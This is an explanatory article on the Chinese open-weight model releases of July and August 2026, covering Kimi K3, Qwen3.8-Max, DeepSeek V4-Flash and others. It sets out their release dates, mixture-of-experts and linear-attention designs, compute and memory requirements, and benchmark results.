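# Qwen3.8-Max and the Chinese open-weight AI releases of July and August 2026

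## What was released, and in what order

Between 16 July and 14 August 2026, five Chinese companies released AI models, most of which anyone can download. The two biggest, Kimi K3 from the startup Moonshot AI and Qwen3.8-Max from Alibaba, were far larger than any earlier Chinese model. Both companies compared their models directly with the best from the leading US developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of the press treated the month as a race, and some outlets ran headlines saying that China was closing the gap with the US.

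### The companies

Moonshot AI is a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek, another startup, became famous in early 2025, when its V3 and R1 models set off a global sell-off in technology shares. It is now preparing for a possible stock-market listing, according to unnamed sources in Oman Observer's *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026), a Reuters story. MiniMax was founded in 2021. It raised HK$4.8 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January and wants a second listing in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax plans to launch giant 2.7 trillion parameter model* (2026). Z.ai is the international brand of Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of a Tsinghua University research group, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Zhipu's shares have also traded in Hong Kong since January.

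Alibaba is the largest of the five. It runs online shops and a large cloud-computing business, and it develops custom chips. Its Qwen team has released open models steadily for years. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it's second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes Qwen as central to Alibaba's attempt to become China's default supplier of AI.

### Parameters, weights, tokens and APIs

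A language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. It stores what it has learnt in its parameters, numbers that training adjusts a little at a time to improve the predictions. Developers give a model's size as its total number of parameters. The news reports differ on how much this total matters. Feng (2026), in *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5*, wrote that higher figures generally indicate stronger models, while Reuters warned that a higher figure does not automatically make a model better.

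A model's weights are its parameters, stored as a file. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download, run on their own machines and adapt, under whatever licence the developer sets. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their leading models. News reports often call open-weight models "open source", which is imprecise because a developer can publish the weights without releasing the training data and code used to produce them.

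Most of the models here use a mixture-of-experts design. Large parts of such a model are split into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them to process each piece of text. Kimi K3 has 896 routed experts and uses 16 at a time. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that this leaves 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters active at any moment, just under 4%. The rest must still be kept in memory because the next piece of text may use them.

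Those pieces of text, called tokens, are often short words or parts of longer ones. Models read and write in tokens, and companies charge by the token. Moonshot's price, for instance, is $15 for every million tokens that K3 writes. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max can both handle a million, enough for a large software codebase or hundreds of pages of documents.

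Few people will run a 1.56-terabyte model themselves. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI computation. Most customers will instead use an API, which lets them send text over the internet to a model on the developer's or a hosting company's computers and pay by the token. An API launch and a release of weights are therefore separate events, often days or weeks apart, and much of the confusion about this period comes from treating them as one.

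### The calendar

| Date (2026) | Developer | Event | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | MiniMax | Reuters reports plans for a giant open-weight model | 2.7 trillion (planned) |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 launches in apps and by API | 2.8 trillion |
| 19 July | Alibaba | Preview of Qwen3.8-Max on Alibaba's own platforms | 2.4 trillion |
| 27 July | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 weights | 2.8 trillion |
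| 31 July | DeepSeek | V4-Flash, by API and as weights | 304 billion |
| 31 July (date less firmly documented) | MiniMax | Announcement of H3, a video model | – |
| 3 August | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max by API | 2.4 trillion |
| 3 August | MiniMax | H3 weights | – |
| 12 August (13 August in China) | Alibaba | Qwen3.8 weights | 2.4 trillion |
| 13 August | DeepSeek | Full release of V4-Pro, by API and in DeepSeek's app | 1.6 trillion (preview version) |
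| 14 August | Alibaba | Weights of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion |
| 14 August | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 launches, with weights to follow | 753 billion |

The first entry is a planned release. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that MiniMax was working on a model with 2.7 trillion parameters and might release it as early as the third quarter. MiniMax declined to comment. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax plans to open-source a 2.7 trillion parameter model*, the largest Chinese models at that point were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0 from the delivery company Meituan, with 1.6 trillion parameters each, and MiniMax's own best model, M3, had 428 billion. The planned model would be more than six times the size of M3 and larger than any existing Chinese model.

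Moonshot took the record eight days later. It launched K3 on Thursday 16 July, promised the weights by 27 July, and published them that day with a technical report. In an unusually frank launch post, Moonshot wrote that K3's overall performance still trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users will notice the difference.

Alibaba did not wait for K3's weights. On Sunday 19 July, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, its Qwen team announced Qwen3.8 on X and opened a preview version to subscribers of its own services, at a tenth of the normal price. Buyers could learn little else about it. Two days later, as TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported, Alibaba had still given no details of the architecture, the training data or the benchmark results, and no date for the weights. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks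 for scoring and comparing models.)

DeepSeek's V4-Flash came next, on Friday 31 July. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists it under that date, and TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) covered it the same day. So did Willison, who found the weights already on Hugging Face, the main public site for downloading models (Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*). Accounts of this period often say mistakenly that it appeared together with Qwen3.8-Max on Monday 3 August. The mistake traces to the Reuters story of that day, which opened with Alibaba's new model and DeepSeek's low prices in a single sentence, as two developments in one contest, and mentioned only much further down that V4-Flash had come out "on Friday".

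Unlike K3, the July release of V4-Flash was an update to a preview that DeepSeek had put out in April. It kept the same design and size, but DeepSeek redid the post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

MiniMax's H3 came out on the same day as Qwen3.8-Max. Yicai's *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026), timed at 10:55 on the morning of 3 August, reports that MiniMax published the weights that day. H3 takes in text, images, video and audio, and generates clips of up to 15 seconds with stereo sound. The two models do not really compete, because Qwen3.8-Max writes code and documents. H3 is also not the 2.7-trillion-parameter language model described in the July reports. The Standard's source had expected H3 before the end of July, which is consistent with an announcement on the 31st.

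On 3 August, Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max to developers through its cloud API and promised to release the weights the following week (Alibaba, 2026). TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported the same plan, along with a small open model with 27 billion parameters.

The weights duly arrived the next week, but on which day? Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* puts the release on 13 August, as do other Chinese accounts. Qwen itself gives 12 August in the news log on its GitHub page. Both are probably right. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026), which reports the announcement by Alibaba's own model-sharing site, carries a time stamp of 00:22 on 13 August. If that is Beijing time, the news broke within minutes of midnight, when it was early afternoon on 12 August in New York. The developer's own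 date is the better one to cite, with a note that it was already the 13th in China. (Readers who look up the Internet Info Agency notice should ignore its figure of 9.5 billion active parameters. The correct number is 95 billion.)

According to Wallstreetcn, the Qwen team had since 2024 released open models of moderate size while offering its larger "Max" model only through Alibaba's services. Qwen2.5-Max was still offered this way in 2025. Qwen3.8 is the first Max-scale model whose weights Alibaba has released. The downloadable version handles only text, while the paid version also accepts images and video.

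DeepSeek moved V4-Pro, its larger model, from preview to full release on 13 August. On 14 August, the last day of the sequence, Alibaba added the 27-billion-parameter model and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. Like V4-Flash, GLM-5.3 is an older model with new post-training; its design is identical to that of GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). SiliconANGLE also called GLM-5.3 open-source, which was premature because Z.ai had said it would publish the weights two weeks after launch, following further safety evaluation, as reported in TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026).

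The wait between first access and open weights varied by company. DeepSeek gave customers access to V4-Flash and released its weights on the same day. Moonshot released K3's weights 11 days after first access. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max nine days after its API launch and 24 days after its preview. Any estimate of China's lag behind the United States in months depends on which of these dates counts as a model's release, and for Qwen3.8-Max the choice can shift the estimate by more than three weeks.

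On 10 September, less than six weeks after releasing V4-Flash, DeepSeek replaced it with V4.1-Flash.

### How investors and the press took it

Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in a 19 July post that Qwen3.8 was "second only to Fable 5", which Feng describes as Anthropic's most capable widely released model at the time. The post included no scores to support the claim. *Alibaba pitches Qwen3.8 Max as 'second only to Fable 5'* (Hsiao, 2026) mentioned the missing benchmarks in its headline, and SiliconANGLE pointed out that Alibaba had published a full set of results with its previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, two months earlier.

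Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 5.4% on Monday 20 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*. When the shares rose, nobody outside the company had yet published a measurement of the model.

*Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026) reports that Alibaba's shares rose again on 3 August, by 7% in Hong Kong and 4.5% in early New York trading. This time investors had some evidence to react to, because Alibaba announced that Qwen3.8-Max ranked second in the world for images and fifth for text on Arena.AI, a site that ranks models by user votes. Alibaba's July claim roughly held up for images, where only a version of Fable 5 ranked higher. As Alibaba had worded it, the claim did not hold for text, where four models ranked higher. All four were Anthropic's, so a generous reader could still say that Alibaba was second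 only to Anthropic among companies.

By contrast, Z.ai's shares closed 3.6% lower on 14 August, the day it announced that GLM-5.3 led all open models on several important benchmarks, though they were still at almost 11 times their January offer price, according to Yicai Global's *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3*. These share prices are weak evidence of technical progress.

The press mostly wrote about size and price. Reuters described Chinese firms as fighting to build more powerful systems without making them too expensive to run, citing Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter model and an estimate by the research firm Artificial Analysis that V4-Flash was more than 100 times cheaper than Fable 5. Size describes the releases less well than price does, because although K3 and Qwen3.8-Max were designed to be very large, V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 were no larger than their predecessors.

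In *Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?*, Nusca (2026) described Moonshot's K3 as the Chinese rival for Alibaba to beat and said it had drawn more attention worldwide than anything since DeepSeek's R1. Nusca was struck most by how quickly Alibaba had replaced its flagship, in about two months, when Moonshot had taken a year to get from K2 to K3. TechNode reported that demand for K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's capacity within days of the launch, and that the company stopped taking new consumer subscriptions.

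Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that many business tasks do not need the best model in the industry, only one that is "good enough, affordable, transparent and accessible". If Su's explanation of that demand is right, Chinese developers could win many customers while remaining well behind, and their popularity would be poor evidence about the gap.

The gap between the Chinese and US models was also changing during this period. The US company SpaceXAI released an upgrade, Grok 4.6, in the same week as GLM-5.3. By Moonshot's own account, K3 was behind two US models on the day it launched, so there was a gap in July. Measuring that gap in time requires knowing when a US laboratory first had a model as good as K3 or Qwen3.8-Max, and therefore a reliable way to decide what "as good as" means. Parameter counts, prices, licences, test scores and users' votes have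 all been offered as evidence. Which of these, if any, measures the gap?

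## What the published designs show about size

Most headlines reported parameter counts, which are the easiest evidence to check because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. Moonshot and Alibaba have also published enough about K3 and Qwen3.8-Max for an outsider to work out what the parameters do. The two models have closely related designs, and each is largely an enlarged version of a design its developer had already tried.

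### How a mixture-of-experts layer handles a token

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Inside the model each token is a vector, a list of numbers that changes a little at every layer. The list has 7,168 numbers in K3 and 8,192 in Qwen3.8-Max. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector on its own. The experts are in the feed-forward part. When a token's vector reaches one of K3's expert layers, this happens:

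1. The router, which is a single matrix, turns the vector into 896 scores, one for each expert.
2. The model adds a small correction to each score, which spreads the work evenly over the experts, and picks the 16 experts with the highest totals.
3. Each of the 16, a small neural network of its own, processes the vector.
4. The model multiplies each result by a weight based on that expert's score and adds the results up. The 16 weights sum to one.
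5. Two shared experts, which process every token regardless of the scores, add their results too.

The next token may go to a different set of 16 experts, and the same token gets a new selection at the next layer. Qwen3.8-Max works the same way. Each layer has 512 experts, and each token uses 10 of them plus one shared expert.

| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.78 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
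| Active parameters | 104 billion | 95 billion |
| Active share | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Layers | 93 | 92 |
| Linear-attention layers | 69 | 69 |
| Full-attention layers | 24 | 23 |
| Experts per layer | 896 | 512 |
| Experts chosen per token | 16 | 10 |
| Shared experts | 2 | 1 |

Accounts of K3 differ on its number of layers and active parameters, partly because Moonshot's launch post gave neither figure. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, written before the technical report came out, lists the active count as undisclosed. Moonshot AI's technical report gives 93 layers and 104.2 billion active parameters. Tim Rots (2026), in *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation*, rebuilt the design in code from the report and counted 104.1 billion active parameters out of 2.778 trillion. One of the 93 layers has an ordinary feed-forward part with no experts, so a count of 92 is correct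 only for the expert layers.

The published dimensions also show that roughly 98% of the total parameters in both K3 and Qwen3.8-Max belong to experts that run only when the router picks them. Each expert consists of three matrices. In K3 each matrix measures 3,584 by 3,072, so one expert has about 33 million parameters, and 896 experts in each of 92 layers come to 2.72 trillion. In Qwen3.8-Max each expert has about 50 million parameters, and together they come to 2.37 trillion. Of K3's 104 billion active parameters, only about 49 billion belong to chosen experts. The rest (attention, shared experts and some smaller parts) run for every token.

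Moonshot's experiments for K2, its previous model, suggest that this idle capacity is useful. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) reports that when the team held training computation fixed, adding experts consistently lowered the model's error on text it had not trained on. Extra experts take up memory but need hardly any more computation, so a developer with enough memory gets a better model from the same amount of computation.

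Total size is still not a good predictor of performance across developers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's K2, compares a mixture-of-experts model that has 36 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. The smaller model scored higher on two tests of agents, one set in a bank and one in a computer terminal.

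### Three layers of linear attention to one of full attention

Attention is the part of a model that needs a lot of computation and memory when inputs are long. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. In full attention, the layer compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values. The millionth token therefore needs about a million comparisons. An input of n tokens needs about n²/2 in all, which is 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, explains that doubling the text quadruples the work. The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in a store called the KV cache.

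Linear attention replaces this growing store with one of fixed size. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea through several versions. In the simplest, the layer keeps a matrix S that links keys to values. When a token arrives with key k and value v, the layer adds the product vkᵀ to S. To look something up, it multiplies S by a query. Because S never grows, processing the millionth token takes no more computation than processing the tenth.

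The drawback is interference. Suppose the same key turns up twice, first with value v₁ and later with v₂. Looking it up then returns v₁ + v₂, a blur of the two, and over a long text such blurs accumulate. A later version called DeltaNet corrects the memory instead of just adding to it:

S_new = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Sk is the value the memory currently returns for the key k, so v − Sk is the error, and β sets how much of the error to remove. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the update replaces the old value completely, and looking up k then returns exactly v₂. Links to keys at right angles to k do not change.

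DeltaNet still keeps old material that no new key overwrites. Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.8-Max uses, first multiplies the whole matrix by a number between 0 and 1, recomputed for each token, so that old links fade. Kimi Delta Attention, K3's version, has a separate fading rate for each of the key's 128 channels, so the model can drop some information quickly and keep the rest.

In K3 the memory is one 128-by-128 matrix for each attention head, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. (A head is one of several copies of the attention calculation that run side by side in a layer.) With 96 heads in each of 69 layers, the memory holds about 109 million numbers, or 434 megabytes at 32 bits each, whether the input is one paragraph or a million tokens.

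A memory of fixed size cannot hold everything, and Chen and colleagues note that plain linear attention typically recalls details from far back less well than full attention. Both companies therefore kept some full attention. Qwen3.8-Max has 23 groups of four layers, and each group has three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full-attention layer. K3 uses the same arrangement with its own kind of linear attention, and adds one more full-attention layer at the end.

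Moonshot had chosen the three-to-one ratio in Kimi Linear, an experimental model with 48 billion parameters, where it gave the best balance of quality and speed. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) includes K3 among seven models from 2026 whose median share of full attention is also a quarter. The sample is small and laboratories read each other's reports, so this is weaker evidence for the ratio than independent results would be.

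Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 is essentially a production version of Kimi Linear, 58 times as large. Qwen3.8-Max is even more clearly an enlargement of an earlier model. *Qwen3.5 397B A17B GGUF* describes an earlier Alibaba model with the same 512 experts, the same 10 plus 1 active, and the same groups of four layers. For Qwen3.8, Alibaba doubled the length of the token vectors and the inner width of the experts, which made each expert four times as large, and increased the number of layers from 60 to 92. Together these changes multiply the size by about 6.1 (4 × 92/60), from 397 billion parameters to 2.4 trillion. Alibaba therefore reached that size by widening and deepening a model it already had, which takes money and engineering skill but is not by itself a new idea.

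The work in the remaining full-attention layers still grows with the square of the input length. Mixing in linear attention cuts this work to about a quarter at any length, so it still dominates for long enough inputs. The cache of keys and values for earlier tokens also keeps growing. K3 compresses each token's keys and values to a vector of 512 numbers in each full-attention layer, using a technique DeepSeek introduced called Multi-head Latent Attention. Qwen3.8-Max stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its full-attention layers, so its cache grows three to four times as fast as K3's.

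vLLM's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, gives an idea of what this means for a company with many users. The memory left over on its test machines could hold 25 requests at the model's standard window of 262,144 tokens, or 506 requests of 9,240 tokens each. (The version of Qwen3.8 that people can download needs an extra setting to reach a million tokens.) Even the fixed-size memory is not quite fixed in practice. Companies that run K3 want to reuse work when a user sends the same long document again, and for that they have to save copies of the memory along the way. vLLM saves one every 32,000 tokens or so.

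Moonshot has since changed the resource-intensive quarter of K3's layers, which use Multi-head Latent Attention. In August, Chen and colleagues guessed that Kimi K4 would replace this form of attention because it suits agents poorly. An agent's tools keep returning long outputs that the model must process on top of a long history. Moonshot made the change sooner, in K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November. According to Raschka, K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 linear layers, but in the other 24 a learned index selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each query.

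### What K3 adds

Besides its version of linear attention, K3 has two components that Qwen3.8-Max lacks. One is Attention Residuals. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on, so by the 90th layer, the second layer's contribution is one term in a very long sum. With Attention Residuals, each layer instead takes a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs, using weights learned in training, much as attention does with tokens.

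K3 groups its 93 layers into seven blocks of 12 and one of nine and mixes the outputs of the blocks, because mixing every layer's output separately would require moving a great deal of data between chips. Raschka, citing the technical report, says the method adds an overhead of about 4% in training and 2% in use. According to Chen and colleagues, it makes training 1.25 times as efficient, so a model reaches the same quality with a fifth less computation.

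The other addition is Stable LatentMoE, a modified expert layer. The experts of a model this large sit on many chips, and every token's vector has to travel to 16 experts and back. K3 first compresses the vector to 3,584 numbers, half its full length. The experts work on the short version, and K3 expands their combined result back to full length. The router still scores the full vector, so it loses no information when choosing experts. Chen and colleagues suggest that this let Moonshot go from eight chosen experts in K2 to 16 in K3 without sending more data over the network.

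"Stable" refers to measures to keep numbers from growing out of control and experts from getting too much or too little work. With 16 of 896 experts chosen for each token, each expert's fair share is one token in 56. Developers often try to reach that share by raising or lowering the corrections in step 2 by a small fixed amount, but this requires tuning and reacts slowly. Moonshot's method, Quantile Balancing, uses all the scores from one batch of training text to calculate the corrections that would have given every expert close to its fair share, then applies them to the next batch.

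Some of the gains came from smaller changes. Kimi Linear's software divided by the accumulated fading of the memory, and when the fading was strong, the results could be too large for the 16-bit numbers that chips handle fastest. Part of the calculation therefore ran on slower circuits. For K3, Moonshot AI limited how much the memory can fade to a factor of e⁻⁵ per token. Over a block of 16 tokens, the divisor can then be no smaller than e⁻⁸⁰, so the results fit in 16-bit numbers and the whole calculation runs on the fast circuits.

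### The claim of 2.5 times better scaling

Moonshot says that these changes, "together with refined training and data recipes", improve "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over K2. The figure comes from scaling-law curves in the technical report. Such curves show how a model's quality, usually measured by its error in predicting text, improves with more training computation. A 2.5-fold gain means that K2's recipe needs 2.5 times as much computation as K3's to reach the same quality.

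The claimed factor of 2.5 is plausible, but it combines the effects of the design and the training data. It does not mean that K3 is 2.5 times as good at anything, or 2.5 times as cheap to run. If Attention Residuals account for a factor of 1.25, and if the gains multiply (they may not), everything else contributes a factor of two, and better training text could be a large part of that. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, because Moonshot has not released its training data.

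Moonshot's factor of 2.5 compares its own models, and K2 came out in July 2025, so the figure covers about a year of progress at one company. This is the figure's main limitation as evidence about the gap between China and the United States. If Anthropic or OpenAI improved by more than that over the same year, Moonshot fell further behind even if its reported gains are accurate.

### Computation and memory

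A model performs about two operations per token for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. That gives 208 billion operations per token for K3 and 190 billion for Qwen3.8-Max. If all of K3's parameters were active, it would need 5.6 trillion, about 27 times as many. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to genaiassembling, so it needs less than half of K3's computation per token.

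The rule leaves out the work of comparing each new token with earlier ones, a serious omission for long inputs. In K3's full-attention layers, each earlier token adds roughly 1.2 million operations to processing a new one. At about 170,000 tokens this extra work equals the 208 billion operations of the basic rule, and at a million tokens it is about six times as much. If all 93 layers used full attention, the extra work would equal the basic rule's figure at about 45,000 tokens. Inputs this long occur in practice. When Chen and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent to test K3's speed, the median input was 142,000 tokens.

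The memory a model needs depends on its total parameters and the number of bits per parameter. Developers usually train models at 16 bits per parameter and can later round the parameters to eight or four bits (quantisation). At 16 bits (two bytes) each, Qwen's 2.4 trillion parameters should take 4.8 terabytes. vLLM's guide lists the actual size of each version and the number of chips it needs. The chip counts here are for NVIDIA's B300, which has 268 gigabytes of memory.

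| Qwen3.8 version | Calculated size | Actual size | B300 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4.8 TB | 4.9 TB | 24 |
| 8-bit | 2.4 TB | 2.5 TB | 16 |
| 4-bit | 1.2 TB | 1.45 TB | 8 |

The same guide opens with a command for running the 16-bit version on two servers, which would normally mean 16 chips. The weights alone take 4.9 terabytes, which is more than 16 of any chip in vLLM's table can hold. Sixteen B300s have 4.3 terabytes of memory, and sixteen of AMD's MI355X chips, which have the most memory of any in the table, have 4.6. Two servers are enough for the 8-bit version, so the claim that Qwen3.8 runs on two eight-chip servers is best read as referring to that version.

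The 4-bit files are larger than four bits per parameter would imply. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 terabytes at that rate, but its weights take 1.56. According to Moonshot AI's configuration file, only the routed experts are in 4-bit form, and every group of 32 expert parameters shares an extra 8-bit scaling number. The 2.72 trillion expert parameters therefore take up 1.45 terabytes, and the other 57 billion or so, at 16 bits each, add 0.11, for a total of 1.56.

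K3 is therefore the larger model, but its file is less than a third of the size of Qwen's 16-bit release. Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit weights during post-training so that rounding would do little harm. The 4-bit versions of Qwen3.8 in vLLM's list come from other organisations, which rounded the weights after Alibaba had finished training.

Moonshot's and Alibaba's hardware advice is hard to compare. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for running K3 efficiently, but the minimum is much lower. Chen and colleagues found that K3 does not fit on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips but does fit on one with eight B300s. On the B300 server, total output rose only until about eight sessions were running at once. Beyond that, the server ran out of room to store earlier tokens and had to keep reprocessing the same text. On Qwen3.8's model card, Alibaba gives no minimum and recommends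 its own API.

With 4-bit weights, either model runs on a single newest-generation server. Such a server is far beyond a hobbyist's budget, but a university or a medium-sized company could afford one, if it can get the chips. On eight B300s, vLLM measured 133 tokens per second for a single user of Qwen3.8, and 304 with a built-in feature that drafts several tokens ahead.

### Why total size does not reveal training effort

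A larger model doesn't necessarily mean that its developer spent more on training, though people often assume so. The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × active parameters × training tokens, which doesn't include the total number of parameters. For each token, training takes two operations per active parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

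K2 is a good worked example because Moonshot published all the formula's inputs. *Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, so training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The same calculation can't be done for Qwen3.8-Max, because Alibaba has published the number of active parameters but not the number of training tokens. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Alibaba did publish a token count for Qwen3-Next, a small model with an early version of the same design, whose model card gives 15 trillion. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, and training it would have taken about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations with 15 trillion tokens or about 2.6 × 10²⁵ with 45 trillion. Both token counts are reasonable guesses.

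A smaller model can easily take more compute to train than a larger one. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the smaller model here, has 49 billion active parameters. Training it on about 29 trillion tokens would take as much compute as the lower of the two guesses for Qwen, and training it on more tokens would exceed that guess.

Even a complete figure from the formula would leave out training efficiency and post-training. If Moonshot had trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, the formula would give 3.2 times K2's computation, but a recipe 2.5 times as efficient would make that equivalent to about eight times K2's training. Post-training has also become a large undertaking. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, small isolated computers in which K3 could practise and take tests as an agent. That work added no parameters, and neither did DeepSeek's retraining of V4-Flash.

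### Which US laboratories publish their sizes

US developers that publish parameter counts are generally the ones that release weights, since anyone with the weights can count the parameters. NVIDIA does both for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Raschka's notes also cover Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, and Meta's small Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. Researchers who compare closed models with others have to omit the closed models' sizes, as *K2-Horizon* does for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in its table of sizes.

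Sizes can therefore be compared reliably only among open models. K3 has almost three times as many parameters as Inkling and five times as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra, and by that measure Chinese companies were well ahead of US ones in the summer of 2026. But K3 and Qwen3.8-Max were meant to rival Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can say whether K3 is larger or smaller than those models.

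Moonshot thinks model size affects the gap between open and closed models. According to genaiassembling's summary of its technical report, the company argues that open developers have spent two years improving post-training while their models stayed at around a trillion parameters. If this continues, Moonshot expects open models to end up much like one another while the best closed models pull further ahead. DeepSeek's plan for V4 puts more emphasis on processing long inputs efficiently.

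K3's results do not settle which view is right. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 mostly beat the smaller open model GLM-5.2, which fits the argument, but Moonshot had also improved the data, the design and the post-training. K3 still trails Fable 5 overall. Anthropic may have achieved this lead with a larger model, or with a smaller one and better training, but we cannot tell which from the published designs.

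## DeepSeek V4-Flash: the effect of retraining, and the cost of running each model

Of that summer's releases, V4-Flash comes closest to a controlled experiment that separates the effect of training from that of size. DeepSeek says the July version "was only re-post-trained". If that is right, any difference between the two versions' scores comes from post-training.

### What DeepSeek changed

V4-Flash is the smaller of two models that DeepSeek previewed on 24 April. It has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token, against V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion and 49 billion. (The July download of V4-Flash contains 304 billion, because DeepSeek attached a small draft model that proposes several tokens ahead. The main model checks every proposal, so the addition affects speed and not the quality of the answers.)

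DeepSeek pre-trained the V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to NVIDIA's product page *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026). The formula used for K2 gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations for V4-Flash and 9.4 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro. V4-Pro therefore took about three times as much computation as K2, and slightly more than the lower estimate for Qwen3.8-Max.

*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes how DeepSeek post-trained the V4 models. The team first built more than ten specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work. They trained each specialist on worked examples and then by trial and error, in which the model generated several answers to the same question and training favoured the higher-scoring ones. The team then merged the specialists into one model. This model generated its own answers to training questions, and training pushed each answer towards what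 the relevant specialist would have produced. This last step distils DeepSeek's own models, so it has no bearing on the claim that Chinese companies keep costs low by distilling American ones.

DeepSeek has not explained how the second round of post-training differed from the first. Better data, more computation or a new method could each have produced the gains.

### Before and after

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the new version of V4-Flash on the day it came out. It scored 50 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, up from 40 for the earlier version. The V4-Pro preview, which has 5.6 times as many parameters, had scored 44.

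V4-Flash improved on every test in the index, but by very different amounts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests completing tasks by typing commands into a terminal, it gained 17 points and reached 79%. On GDPval-AA, in which judges compare two models' attempts at the same piece of office work, its Elo rating rose from 1,189 to 1,559, which means the July version would win about 89% of direct comparisons with the April one. The gains outside agent work were mostly smaller: 5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, 3 on a test of reading long documents, and 1 on GPQA Diamond, a science test on which V4-Flash was already at 90%. An exception was CritPt, a test of physics reasoning, where it gained 9 points.

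AA-Omniscience, one part of the index, asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. V4-Flash answered 37% correctly in both April and July. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, rose from −23 to −16 because it declined more questions and got fewer wrong, about 53 out of 100 instead of 60. The new version has no more factual knowledge than the old one. That is what one would expect if DeepSeek redid only the post-training, as it says, because a model picks up most of its factual knowledge in the main training run.

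Nor did V4-Flash score higher by thinking at greater length. It wrote 206 million tokens to complete the index, 12% fewer than the preview.

DeepSeek's own results show larger gains, such as a rise from 61.8 to 82.7 on Terminal Bench 2.1, but they should be read with more care. Dale (2026), in *DeepSeek V4正式版来了，新能力浮出水面，性价比之王开战*, compared that 82.7 with the V4-Pro preview's 67.9 and warned that the older score came from version 2.0 of the test. The V4-Flash preview scored 56.9 on version 2.0, according to Codersera's *DeepSeek V4 Pro vs Flash*, so using that score as the baseline would overstate the gain from retraining by about five points. DeepSeek's model card, which NVIDIA reproduces, avoids this problem by giving both previews' scores on 2.1.

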